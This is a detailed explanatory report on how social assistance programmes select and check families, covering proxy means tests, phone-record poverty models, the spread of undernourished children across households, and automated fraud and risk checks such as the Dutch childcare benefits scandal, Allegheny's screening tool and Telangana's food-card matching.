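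Even when Brown and colleagues nearly doubled the number of traits, the formulas with a fixed line still missed well over half of the poorest fifth. Adding data on recent shocks and food shortages hardly improved the selection, and fitting a separate formula to households with children under five did not help much either.

A high R² is also an unreliable guide to how well a formula finds the poor. Burkina Faso had the highest R², but selecting the lowest 20% of scores there missed 52% of the poorest fifth. In Nigeria, where R² was 0.58, the same cutoff missed 39%. This may be because a formula can explain a lot of variation by separating comfortable city families from everyone else, which does little to rank the poorest families.

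Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes in the surveys, since a family that forgot some of its spending would look poorer than it was. In the five countries where interviewers returned to the same households, the researchers averaged consumption over the visits. This improved accuracy in most cases, but not enough to change their conclusions.

They also simulated how each method would affect poverty. Every scheme had the same budget, just enough to lift all the poor to the poverty line if the government knew exactly what each family needed. Most methods cut the poverty rate from 20% to only about 16%. The ordinary PMT did slightly better on average than equal payments to everyone, but worse in a third of the countries. The PMT reduced the poverty gap, which also counts how far people are below the line, by 27%. Equal payments reduced it by roughly as much, as did a simple demographic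 scorecard that paid a fixed sum for each elderly, widowed, disabled or orphaned person and for up to three children per household. The quantile version did best, with a poverty rate about one percentage point lower than under the ordinary PMT.

A PMT can send half of its money to the poorest fifth and still barely beat a scheme that sends them a fifth of it. Suppose the poor fall short of the poverty line by a quarter of it on average. The budget is then 5% of the line per person if everyone shares it, or about 63% if only the 8% whom the formula selects share it. A poor family that the formula selects gets more than twice what it needs to escape poverty, but four out of five poor families get nothing.

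The simulation left out the cost of running each scheme. Including it would favour the simpler ones. The simulation also used newly collected scores. When the researchers added a delay of a year or two between survey and payment, the scorecards overtook the PMT.

### Why critics and defenders report different errors

Stephen Kidd, a social policy specialist at the consultancy Development Pathways, is one of the PMT's most persistent critics. He co-wrote *Targeting the Poorest*, a 2011 publication from Australia's aid agency, AusAID, that describes the test as a "simple rationing mechanism". *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017) puts the error built into the formula at around 50% when a programme covers the poorest 20%, and around 60% when it covers the poorest 10%. Long gaps between surveys and interviewers who take short cuts add to this error. The paper also argues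 that PMTs divide communities, because people can't see why one poor family was chosen and its neighbour wasn't. An appeals process can't easily fix this, because if families could appeal on the ground that they were poor, over half of the intended recipients would have a case.

*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) examined 42 schemes in 25 countries. Among those that used a proxy means test (PMT), Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro missed 96% of its intended recipients and Peru's Juntos missed 46%. Mongolia's universal payment for children missed 1% of the poorest fifth of children. South Africa's Child Support Grant, which uses a simple income test to screen out better-off families, missed no measurable share of the poorest fifth.

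*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, begins its defence of targeting with the budget. A government that can afford to help only some of the poor will leave others out whatever method it uses. Each payment to a family that isn't poor then uses money that could have gone to one that is, so reducing inclusion errors also reduces exclusion errors.

*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes an imaginary economy of ten people, four of them poor, who need $40 in total to reach the poverty line. The government has $30. Sharing it equally leaves nobody out, but only $12 reaches the poor, which closes 30% of the gap and lifts no one over the line. If the $30 instead goes to two poor people who need $21 between them, both escape poverty and just over half of the gap closes. The second plan is still worse by exclusion error, because it misses half of the poor.

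The two sides' error rates differ partly because each side divides by a different group. Suppose a programme has 50 places for 1,000 households and uses a score that explains half of the variation in consumption. With normal distributions, about 20 places go to the poorest 50 households, another 20 to others among the poorest 200, and 10 to households outside the poorest 200.

| Measure | This score | A perfect score |
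|---|---|---|
| Share of the poorest 50 left out | 60% | 0% |
| Share of the poorest 200 left out | 80% | 75% |
| Share of places going outside the poorest 200 | 20% | 0% |

A critic could truthfully report an error of 80%, and a defender an error of 20%, for the same list of families. Development Pathways uses both exclusion measures in the table, one against a scheme's intended coverage and the other among the poorest 20%. The 75% in the last column is entirely due to the programme's size. Kidd and Athias acknowledge that low coverage explains some of the exclusion from small programmes.

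The published figures also mix two kinds of failure. In *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers*, Devereux, Masset and colleagues call them errors by eligibility and errors by poverty. In Pakistan, where the usual cut-off is 32, it is an error by eligibility if a family with a score of 30 never gets its money. If a very poor family is left out because it scores 40, that is an error by poverty, even though officials applied the rule correctly. Simulations like those for the nine African countries contain only errors by poverty, while surveys of running programmes pick up both.

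The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the budget is fixed. Kidd and his co-authors want governments to spend more, and they think programmes covering everyone are the way to achieve that. Their figures are good evidence that narrow programmes miss most poor families, but they don't show that a universal programme would do more with the same money. Simulations that hold the budget constant have given mixed results. The African study found little advantage in the ordinary PMT over equal payments. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that every selection method they compared could beat equal payments, provided the planner chose the number of recipients to suit the method.

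### From a poor household to an undernourished child

Even a government that knew every household's consumption would have trouble finding undernourished children. In *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) used body measurements of 390,000 women and children in 30 African countries. They found that about three-quarters of undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%.

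Stunted and wasted children are only slightly concentrated in the poorest households. On average, the poorest fifth of households contained 29% of stunted children and 27% of wasted children, but also 23.5% of all children under five, because poorer families have more children. With about 32% of all children stunted, these averages imply a stunting rate of roughly 40% in the poorest fifth and 30% elsewhere. Most stunted children live in the other households, which have more than three times as many children.

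The result also holds in surveys that measured consumption directly, rather than using a wealth index that counts possessions and housing. In those surveys, about 70% of stunted and wasted children were outside the poorest fifth. The children were also more spread out across richer and poorer households in countries where stunting was more common. This is partly arithmetic, because a fifth of households can't contain most of the stunted children if half of all children are stunted.

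Families may share food unequally. If a household has one and a half times the food it needs, and a girl gets 60% of an equal share, she has only 90% of what she needs. To see how much such inequality mattered, the researchers recalculated the figures as if all the adults in a household had the same body mass index and all its children had the same z-scores. The share of undernourished people who lived in poor households rose only modestly. The test can't rule out a larger effect, because it evened out adults and children separately, so it would miss a family in which the adults eat well and none of the children get enough.

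Disease is another likely cause. A child with diarrhoea absorbs less of what she eats, and a family that can buy more food still can't easily protect her from the neighbours' sewage. In these surveys, parents at all levels of wealth reported recent diarrhoea and fever, and richer families had only a weak tendency to report less. Brown and colleagues also review earlier research which found that, at the same level of wealth, stunting rates differed greatly between countries and were lower where governments spent more on public health. The surveys don't show how much each cause contributes.

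### Could the children's measurements be to blame?

Body measurements contain errors, as the implausible heights in the previous section showed. Random errors would make some children in both rich and poor households appear stunted when they are not, so stunting would look less tied to poverty than it is.

Brown and colleagues checked this by dropping children under 18 months, who are the hardest to measure. Of the remaining stunted children, 29% lived in the poorest fifth, the same share as when the younger children were included. They also found that thinner mothers had thinner and shorter children in every country except Lesotho, which would be unlikely if the measurements were mostly noise.

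As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the children recorded as stunted were not stunted, and that these errors were spread across households in the same way as children in general. Then 23.5% of the misclassified children would be in the poorest fifth. Since 29% of all children recorded as stunted are in that fifth, about 35% of the truly stunted children would have to live there, and nearly two-thirds would still live elsewhere.

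Deaths could also bias the results, since surveys can't measure children who have died, and more children die in poor families. So the researchers counted every child who had died as undernourished. This slightly lowered the share of stunted children who lived in the poorest fifth of households, from 29% to 28%, because deaths were common in the other households too.

### What phone records and machine learning changed

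During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people in its 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. It had no register from which to calculate a PMT, so Aiken and colleagues used phone company records. They surveyed 8,915 phone users, then trained a model to predict each person's poverty from patterns such as how often they made calls. The model could score millions of other users without anyone visiting them.

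The phone survey was too short to measure consumption, so the label was a proxy means test (PMT) score, which explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. Measured against that label, the phone scores missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Choosing whole areas would have missed 61% to 67%. The errors against actual consumption were probably larger, because the model was predicting the PMT score, which is only an estimate of consumption.

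In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared the methods more directly in southern Bangladesh. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households, held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods where residents ranked one another, and calculated 1,578 statistics from each consenting user's phone records. The table gives the share of the poorest households that each method reached. The Togo figures come from a simulated national programme, for which the researchers did have consumption data.

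| Method | Togo, poorest 29% | Bangladesh, poorest 21% |
|---|---|---|
| PMT | 63% | 52% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 60% | 42% |
| Index of possessions | 54% | 40% |
| Phone records | 50% | 32% |
| Poorest areas | 45–48% | 24% |
| Community ranking | not tested | 26% |
| Lottery | 29% | 21% |

Phone records did better than a lottery in both countries, but a PMT did much better than either. GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the Bangladesh programme, says that phone-based selection "matched survey-based methods", which doesn't fit these figures. The phone method did about as well as asking neighbours privately to rate one another, which reached 31%. The Togo column makes the phone method look better than it is, because it includes only households with a usable phone record. In Bangladesh, households without one were ranked last. Even a rule that gave the money to agricultural workers, the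 poorest occupational group, reached 52% in the Togo simulation, slightly better than the phone model.

Community ranking may look worse than it is because the comparison counts choosing a household as a mistake if its consumption was above the cut-off. Residents were more likely than the PMT or the phone model to choose widows and widowers, and they may have been considering hardships other than low consumption.

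Machine learning did little to improve the PMT itself. In Bangladesh, ordinary regression reached 51% of the poorest households, a regression that automatically drops or shrinks weak predictors reached 52%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 48%. Adding phone records to the PMT's traits generally didn't help in Bangladesh either, though *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that it did in Afghanistan. The Bangladesh results suggest that the limit is usually how much information the traits contain about a household, which a better algorithm can't increase.

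The main advantages of phone records are speed and cost. Researchers can train a phone model in a few weeks, according to the Afghan study, while a PMT typically takes many months or years to set up. Scoring one more phone user costs almost nothing, while a PMT interview cost about $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and an estimated $4 in Togo. Aiken and colleagues calculated what share of the welfare gain from free, perfect selection each method would achieve on a budget of about $5 million. In Bangladesh, the PMT achieved 58.5% and phone records 45.1%. In Togo, where the programme had to screen twice as many households, phone records did slightly better, at 68.1% against 65.7%. The researchers then applied both countries' assumptions to the budgets of 95 countries. The PMT was the better choice in 66 and phone records in 10. In the other 19, the better choice depended on whether they used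 the costs and accuracy from Bangladesh or Togo.

Selecting by phone also adds ways to miss people. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone, which matters for a programme that hopes to reach young children through their mothers. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If these hurdles were independent of each other and of the model's errors, about 14 out of every 100 poor people would have got through. In practice they overlap, so the real share could be higher.

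### What a perfect poverty score would still miss

All of these models learn to predict a household's economic position, so making them more accurate improves the estimate of that position but not of an individual child's need. Combining the African studies gives a rough estimate of how many stunted children a programme would reach if it used a PMT to select a fifth of households. Of every 100 stunted children, about 29 live in the poorest fifth of households. The PMT finds about half of those households, and with them 14 or 15 of the children. The remaining places go to about one in eight of the other households, which adds around nine more children.

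| Selection method | Stunted children reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lottery among households | 20 |
| Typical PMT | 23 or 24 |
| Perfect measure of household poverty | 29 |

This assumes that, among equally poor households, a PMT is no more likely to select those with stunted children. A real PMT might do somewhat better, because some of the household traits it scores, such as a bad toilet, also affect children's health. Even so, a perfect poverty score would reach only about five or six more stunted children than an ordinary one.

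Brown and colleagues trained regressions to predict nutrition itself instead of poverty, adding traits such as the mother's education and the child's age. The fifth with the worst predicted nutrition included 37% of underweight women, compared with 25% in the poorest fifth by household wealth alone. The gains were similar for stunted and wasted children. These gains are larger than those from most refinements of a PMT, but the selected group still excludes most undernourished people.

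Brown and colleagues conclude that programmes will need either much more information about individuals or nearly universal coverage. They recommend school meals, maternal health care and sanitation for everyone, especially in countries where undernutrition is widespread. But school meals come too late for an 18-month-old, and universal services cost more than a small cash programme. A government that can't afford universal services could still use a PMT to decide which families get cash, and have health workers measure every young child they can reach, whatever the family's score.

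## Automated eligibility and risk checks on families

Programmes mostly use poverty scores to decide which families to admit. Governments also run automated checks on families who are already claiming a benefit or have come to collect one. Some match claimants' records against other databases, as Britain's travel check does, and some score each claim for likely error or fraud. Others verify identity, for example by comparing a mother's face with a stored photograph, but none of these checks estimates how much a child needs help.

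When an automated check wrongly stops a family's benefit, the family may already have committed that money to rent or a nursery place, and the agency may also demand past payments back. A family that a poverty score wrongly leaves out keeps the income it already had. How much harm a wrongly stopped benefit does depends on what label the model learns, which records it matches, who has to prove a flag wrong, and what the child lives on in the meantime.

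### Fraud records show where officials looked

Nobody knows the truth about most past claims, so a fraud model's label is usually whatever officials found when they investigated.

Suppose 10,000 families of Dutch descent and 10,000 of foreign descent both make mistakes in 2% of claims. Officials check 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, and spot every mistake in the claims they check. They will record 20 mistakes among the families of Dutch descent and 40 among the others. If every unchecked family is labelled honest in the training data, the model will estimate that families of foreign descent are twice as risky. Officials who follow its estimates will then check more of those families, which will widen the recorded gap.

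Training only on the checked families would fix this if officials had picked them at random within each group and examined both groups equally thoroughly. But officials who choose families based on tips or earlier scores aren't picking at random. An agency that wants a usable label has to check a random sample of all claims, including those that look fine.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications for Dutch childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. It found that the tax office was on average up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households received it when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, investigated.

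The Dutch tax office used a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and civil servants gave extra checks to those that scored as risky. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the use of nationality as an input. It also warned that a neutral-looking input such as a postal code can stand in for nationality, so deleting the nationality field might not have been enough. Poor families also scored high, with households earning under €20,000 accounting for 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. This may be partly because poorer parents get larger benefits and so have more to get wrong.

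According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the tax office also kept secret lists of "signals" of possible fraud, some of them unsubstantiated. Being on a list raised a family's risk score, and people had no way to find out why they were on it.

The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called the processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the tax office should have deleted this information in 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million, and the regulator later fined the ministry another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist, according to DutchNews (2022). The tax office stopped using the model after a report by the consultancy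 KPMG.

### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

The label is harder to choose when the goal is to protect a child from her own family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people phone a hotline to report suspected neglect, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on earlier reports about the family, birth records, and records from courts, jails and other county services. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override this.

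Nobody has a record of which children suffered harm, so the developers trained the model to predict whether a court would order a child's removal from home within two years. Removal depends on decisions by officials and a judge, so the training data labels children as safe if they suffer at home unnoticed and as harmed if a court removes them unnecessarily.

ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American civil liberties group, objects that the tool predicts the agency's own future actions. The score also influences which families the county investigates, and therefore which children it is likely to remove, so the tool helps produce the outcomes that its makers use to judge it. The audit raises other problems:

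- The screener sees only the highest score among a household's children. Under the county's rules, this would have put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, against 20% of other households.
- Some inputs record whether a family member has *ever* been in jail or eligible for public benefits, so a parent can do nothing to change them.
- Removing the juvenile probation data would have cost almost no accuracy. The chance that the model ranks a child who was later removed above one who wasn't would have gone from 73.9% to 73.7%.

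The county and the developers can partly defend using removal as the label. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. They dropped that label because, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains, high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. They kept removal because a judge orders it only when the safety concerns are serious. The department also says that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't influence their decision to remove a child. Withholding the score weakens the feedback loop but doesn't eliminate it, because the score still affects whom they investigate.

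Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Two of the three helped to build it. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about half, although that estimate is less certain. Errors fell as well:

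| Share of neglect reports | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

This is decent evidence against the claim that the tool widened racial gaps. It is much weaker evidence about the label, since removal and substantiation are both decisions by the child protection system. A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, measured harm more directly. It randomly gave child protection workers access to a similar score and found that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the score may have freed screeners to concentrate on other parts of the allegations, so the benefit may not have come from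 the accuracy of its predictions.

Screeners use their own judgement alongside the score. In the tool's first year, a glitch caused it to display some wrong scores, and screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and explained away those they disagreed with. Their judgement limits both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from good ones.

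Allegheny County still uses the tool. In October 2026, the county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as the "likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The page did not mention that the model predicts removals. The tool also faces a legal test. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, reported in April that a federal judge had let a disabled couple's lawsuit over the loss of their child go ahead. Their lawyers say a caseworker told the family that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the county's account of who sees the score. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminates against disabled people. It is unclear whether that investigation is still going.

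### Matching the wrong person

A matching system needs no label, but it must identify which records describe the same person. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials use Samagra Vedika, which combines as many as 30 government databases, to check applicants for subsidised food. A family is ineligible if, for example, it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a member has a regular job. Databases spell names and addresses differently, so the system has to accept near matches. Loosening the matching rule finds more of the cars that families own, but also attributes more cars to the wrong people.

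Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, reports that Bismillah Bee, who peels garlic for a living, was denied subsidised food after the system confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She traced the car's real owner herself. Officials agreed that the match was wrong but still turned her down, incorrectly saying that her income was too high. Maher Bee, who has five children, was also denied subsidised food because of a car her family doesn't own. Her husband has a paralysed leg and can't drive. She pays 10 rupees a kilogram for rice instead of three.

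Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, some of them before it introduced the system in 2016. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. The News Minute reported that officials had considered 17 parameters, and that the petitioners' lawyer said cardholders had no chance to respond before the cancellations. By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

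The 7.5% figure isn't necessarily a minimum for the share of cards that the state wrongly cancelled, although the investigation treats it as one. It covers only families who applied, and they were probably more likely to be eligible than those who didn't. But a rejection doesn't prove that a family was ineligible, as Bismillah Bee's case shows. If the rest of the applications had the same approval rate, about 37,000 families would have got their cards back.

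The state says it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases and has corrected most of these errors. It also says the old system of visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a serious argument for automation, but an error rate just under 5% can still do a lot of harm.

### Who has to prove a flag wrong

Suppose 100,000 families receive a benefit and 1% of them are ineligible. An automated check catches 90% of the ineligible families and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

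| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Eligible | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All families | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are correct, for the same reason as with the arm tape in Addis Ababa. Eligible families outnumber ineligible ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among eligible families produces most of the flags.

A high catch rate is therefore not enough to judge a model by. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* reports on a model for detecting child abuse and neglect from American medical insurance claims. It caught 98.5% of the cases but correctly cleared only 9.5% of the other children. Among 100,000 children of whom 1% had suffered abuse or neglect, it would flag 985 correctly and about 89,600 wrongly.

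The effect of the 4,950 wrong flags on families depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials have to show that a family is ineligible before they stop its benefit, and they do this properly, all 4,950 families keep their money. If families have to prove that they are eligible, some will fail, for example because a letter goes to an old address or a mother can't get a document from an employer that has closed down. The table assumes that none of the 900 ineligible families manages to prove its case.

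| Wrongly flagged families that fail to prove eligibility | Eligible families cut off | Exclusion error | Share of those cut off who were ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 990 | 1% | 48% |
| 40% | 1,980 | 2% | 31% |
| All | 4,950 | 5% | 15% |

If more than about 18% of the wrongly flagged families fail, the check removes more eligible families than ineligible ones, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

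The agency may not notice. If 40% fail and it records every unproven case as ineligible, its files will show 2,880 successes from 5,850 flags. The check will seem to be right 49% of the time instead of 15%, and the reported savings will include money withheld from 1,980 eligible families. (Agencies can also manipulate their error rates on purpose.)

A right of appeal helps only if the people hearing the appeal will seriously consider it. In Telangana, officials could overrule the algorithm if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often sided with it. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld decisions against parents. The chairman of the data regulator called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

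### What happens to the child meanwhile

Even a family that eventually proves its case can go without money while it waits. Suppose the agency stops every flagged payment at once and takes three months to settle each case. It avoids 2,700 monthly payments to ineligible families but withholds 14,850 from eligible ones, or five and a half for each wrong payment avoided. Back payments come too late to feed a child during the months without money. Britain's tax authority reduced this problem for Child Benefit when it began giving parents a month to reply before stopping payment.

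Delays matter even more when the benefit is food. India's National Food Security Act entitles young children and pregnant and breastfeeding women to free nutritious meals, and many of them collect take-home rations from local childcare centres. Since July 2025, the government has required facial recognition and a one-time passcode for these rations, to keep out duplicate and fake recipients. According to The South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), 97.87% of about 43.7 million active eligible recipients had passed the identity and face checks by June 2026, while 932,322 had not.

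Nobody outside the government knows whether those people got their food. Two members of parliament asked how many recipients had gone without food or waited for it because of the checks, and the ministry replied with the 97.87% figure. That rate covers only people on the active list, so it can't show whether the checks discouraged anyone from registering.

The differences between states suggest that most failures have little to do with fraud. In Karnataka, 0.06% of recipients had no match, compared with 9.1% in Kerala and 25% in Arunachal Pradesh. Impostors are unlikely to be more than 100 times as common in Kerala as in Karnataka, so differences in how local staff carried out the checks seem a more likely cause. The ministry says that the app works offline, that each person has to complete the match only once, and that a woman who can't come can nominate someone else to collect her ration.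 These safeguards are sensible, but the ministry would have to count how many of the 932,322 received rations to find out whether they work.

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parliamentary inquiry concluded that year that the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", and blamed politicians, officials and courts. The risk model selected which parents to check, but the demands for repayment resulted from laws and officials' decisions.

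According to a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications portal, the Dutch government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for redress by the end of 2025, and it pays each recognised parent at least €30,000. Answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) give an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

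The redress scheme has also made selection errors. People who worked on the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have been recognised. The government won't ask for the money back, which at least avoids repeating the original harm, but NRC found that these cases delayed help for real victims. Parents with further losses are still waiting. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling many of their claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675 to meet the government's end-2027 target.

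Money is also a poor remedy for some of what happened to the children. Authorities placed some children from affected families in care. The government promised to reassess these cases but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), so it is hard to know how many removals the debts contributed to. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, who had brought the case. The following week, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government in parliament about the ruling, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

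### How a tool for helping becomes a tool for catching people

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, asks why systems that governments introduce to help people so often end up policing them. He compared six American systems at two or three points in their history, looking at factors such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of a wrong flag. He classes a system as supportive if the state bears the consequences of its mistakes and as controlling if the recipient does.

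His explanation is that an agency can count the money it saved and the violations it found within one budget year, but it can't easily count the crises that never happened. Ordinary budget pressure therefore favours control. New York's labour department publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but then couldn't document the figure for state auditors. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole agency, with savings as the proxy.

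Automated checks are much harder to undo than to introduce. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud after a single administrative decision in 2013. Reversing that took lawsuits, a change in the law and a $20 million settlement in 2024. Allegheny's tool didn't move towards more control, but its design, including the lack of any appeal, stayed the same through nine years of outside criticism.

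Six hand-picked cases, all coded by one researcher, can't show how common punitive drift is. The two clearest examples are both unemployment systems. When Dedyaev tries to rule out crisis as the cause, he describes both as products of the pandemic, although he dates MiDAS to 2013. His claim that it matters who is harmed by an error is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how typical the cases are.

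Los Angeles County uses a similar risk model to find people who may soon become homeless, and offers them help. If the model flags someone wrongly, that person gets help they might not have needed. None of the features Dedyaev tracked moved towards control in four years. In Washington State, a system that supports young people leaving foster care also kept to its supportive goal, which the legislature there had written into law.

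A children's programme could use its flags in the same way. If the check in the example sent a benefits adviser instead of stopping the money, its 4,950 wrong flags would lead to some unnecessary visits, but no child would lose a meal. This works only if families experience the visit as help. Most American child welfare investigations close without a finding of maltreatment, and families describe them as frightening and invasive, according to Logic(s)'s *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool’s Overestimation of Utility and Risk*. When the visitor can start the process of removing a child, much of the harm from a wrong flag falls on the family, even if the investigator finds nothing.

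## How families, workers and officials change the numbers

Poverty scores and body measurements come from people who often gain or lose by the result. A family wants to qualify, a childcare worker wants her centre to look well run, and a mayor wants votes. Some of them report false information. Others change their behaviour, for example by not buying a television, which can be worse because the family then goes without one. In some of the best-known cases, researchers have found a strange pattern and a plausible motive, but nobody has shown that the motive caused the pattern.

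### Did Brazilian mothers hold back their children's growth?

Brazil's Bolsa Alimentação programme paid poor families cash on condition that they used preventive health services. Its designers expected the children to grow better, but *Conditional cash transfers are associated with a small reduction in the rate* (Morris et al., 2004) found that they gained slightly less weight. The study covered four municipalities in the north-east, where administrative errors had kept some selected families from getting the money. The errors were close to random, so these families made a good comparison group. Six months after payments began, the 1,387 children under seven whose families received the money were 0.13 standard deviations lighter for their age than the 502 in matched families that did not.

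The researchers also copied up to ten past weights from the health card of each child under three, covering 472 children in the programme and 158 outside it. Each extra month of benefit was associated with 31 g less weight gain. Healthy girls gain a little over 200 g a month in their second year, so this is about a seventh of normal growth. Over six months the shortfall is nearly 190 g, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations for an 18-month-old, close to the gap the researchers found by comparing the two groups directly.

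Morris and colleagues suggest that mothers may have thought the benefit would stop if their children started to grow well. If so, mothers would have had to keep their children's weight down by feeding them less than they could, because a reading on a scale is hard to fake. But the researchers inferred this motive from the weights and did not test it. The two groups of families may also have differed in ways that the matching did not account for. Either way, their advice that programmes should not appear to reward poor growth is sensible, because telling mothers that a healthy weight won't end the payments costs almost nothing.

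A much larger study covers Bolsa Família, the national programme that absorbed Bolsa Alimentação. *Brazil's Bolsa Família conditional cash transfer and child malnutrition* (Falcão, Tedde and colleagues, 2025) used linked government records on 3,116,138 children born between 2008 and 2015 to compare those whose families received the benefit with those from similar backgrounds whose families did not. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

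| Children | Odds ratio for stunting | Odds ratio for wasting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Mother had 8 or more years of school | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Mother had 4 to 7 years | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Mother had 3 years or less | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Urban | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| Rural | 0.77 | 1.08 |

Apart from the extra wasting, the table doesn't fit well with the story that mothers underfed children to keep the payments. Families whose mothers had little schooling probably depended most on the money and so had the strongest reason to keep a child thin, yet the link between the programme and wasting was weakest among them. A child underfed for years would also tend to be short, but children in the programme were less likely to be stunted. Eligibility depended on income and family composition, so having a thin child didn't help a family keep the payments, though some mothers may not have known that.

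This study also has weaknesses. It was not randomized, and 88% of the children received the benefit. At their last measurement, children in the programme were 40 months old on average and the others were 27 months old, but the analysis did not adjust for age. Falcão and colleagues also had no data on what the children ate or how often they were ill. They do not discuss the motive that Morris and colleagues proposed, which remains a guess about four municipalities more than twenty years ago.

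### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Every three or four years, Indonesia's government sends interviewers to about 25 million households to ask about their housing and possessions, and it uses the answers to calculate poverty scores. People often say that families throw a tarp over the television or the motorbike when they see an interviewer coming. A more serious worry is that families will stop buying things that make them look less poor. When England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth, people boarded up their windows and went without the daylight.

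Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, looked for both responses. They persuaded the government to randomly vary two questions in the 2015 census across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers asked either whether the household had a flat-screen television or how many rooms its home had. They also asked about either mobile-phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The government didn't use these answers to select anyone, but families could not have known that. Officials had told meetings in every village that the census would help decide who got benefits, and they kept the formula secret.

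About six months later, a separate national survey asked roughly 300,000 households all four questions. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report owning one. The research network J-PAL reports a fall of 1.7 percentage points from a base of 11% in *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies on Reported and Actual Asset Ownership*. A year later, the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

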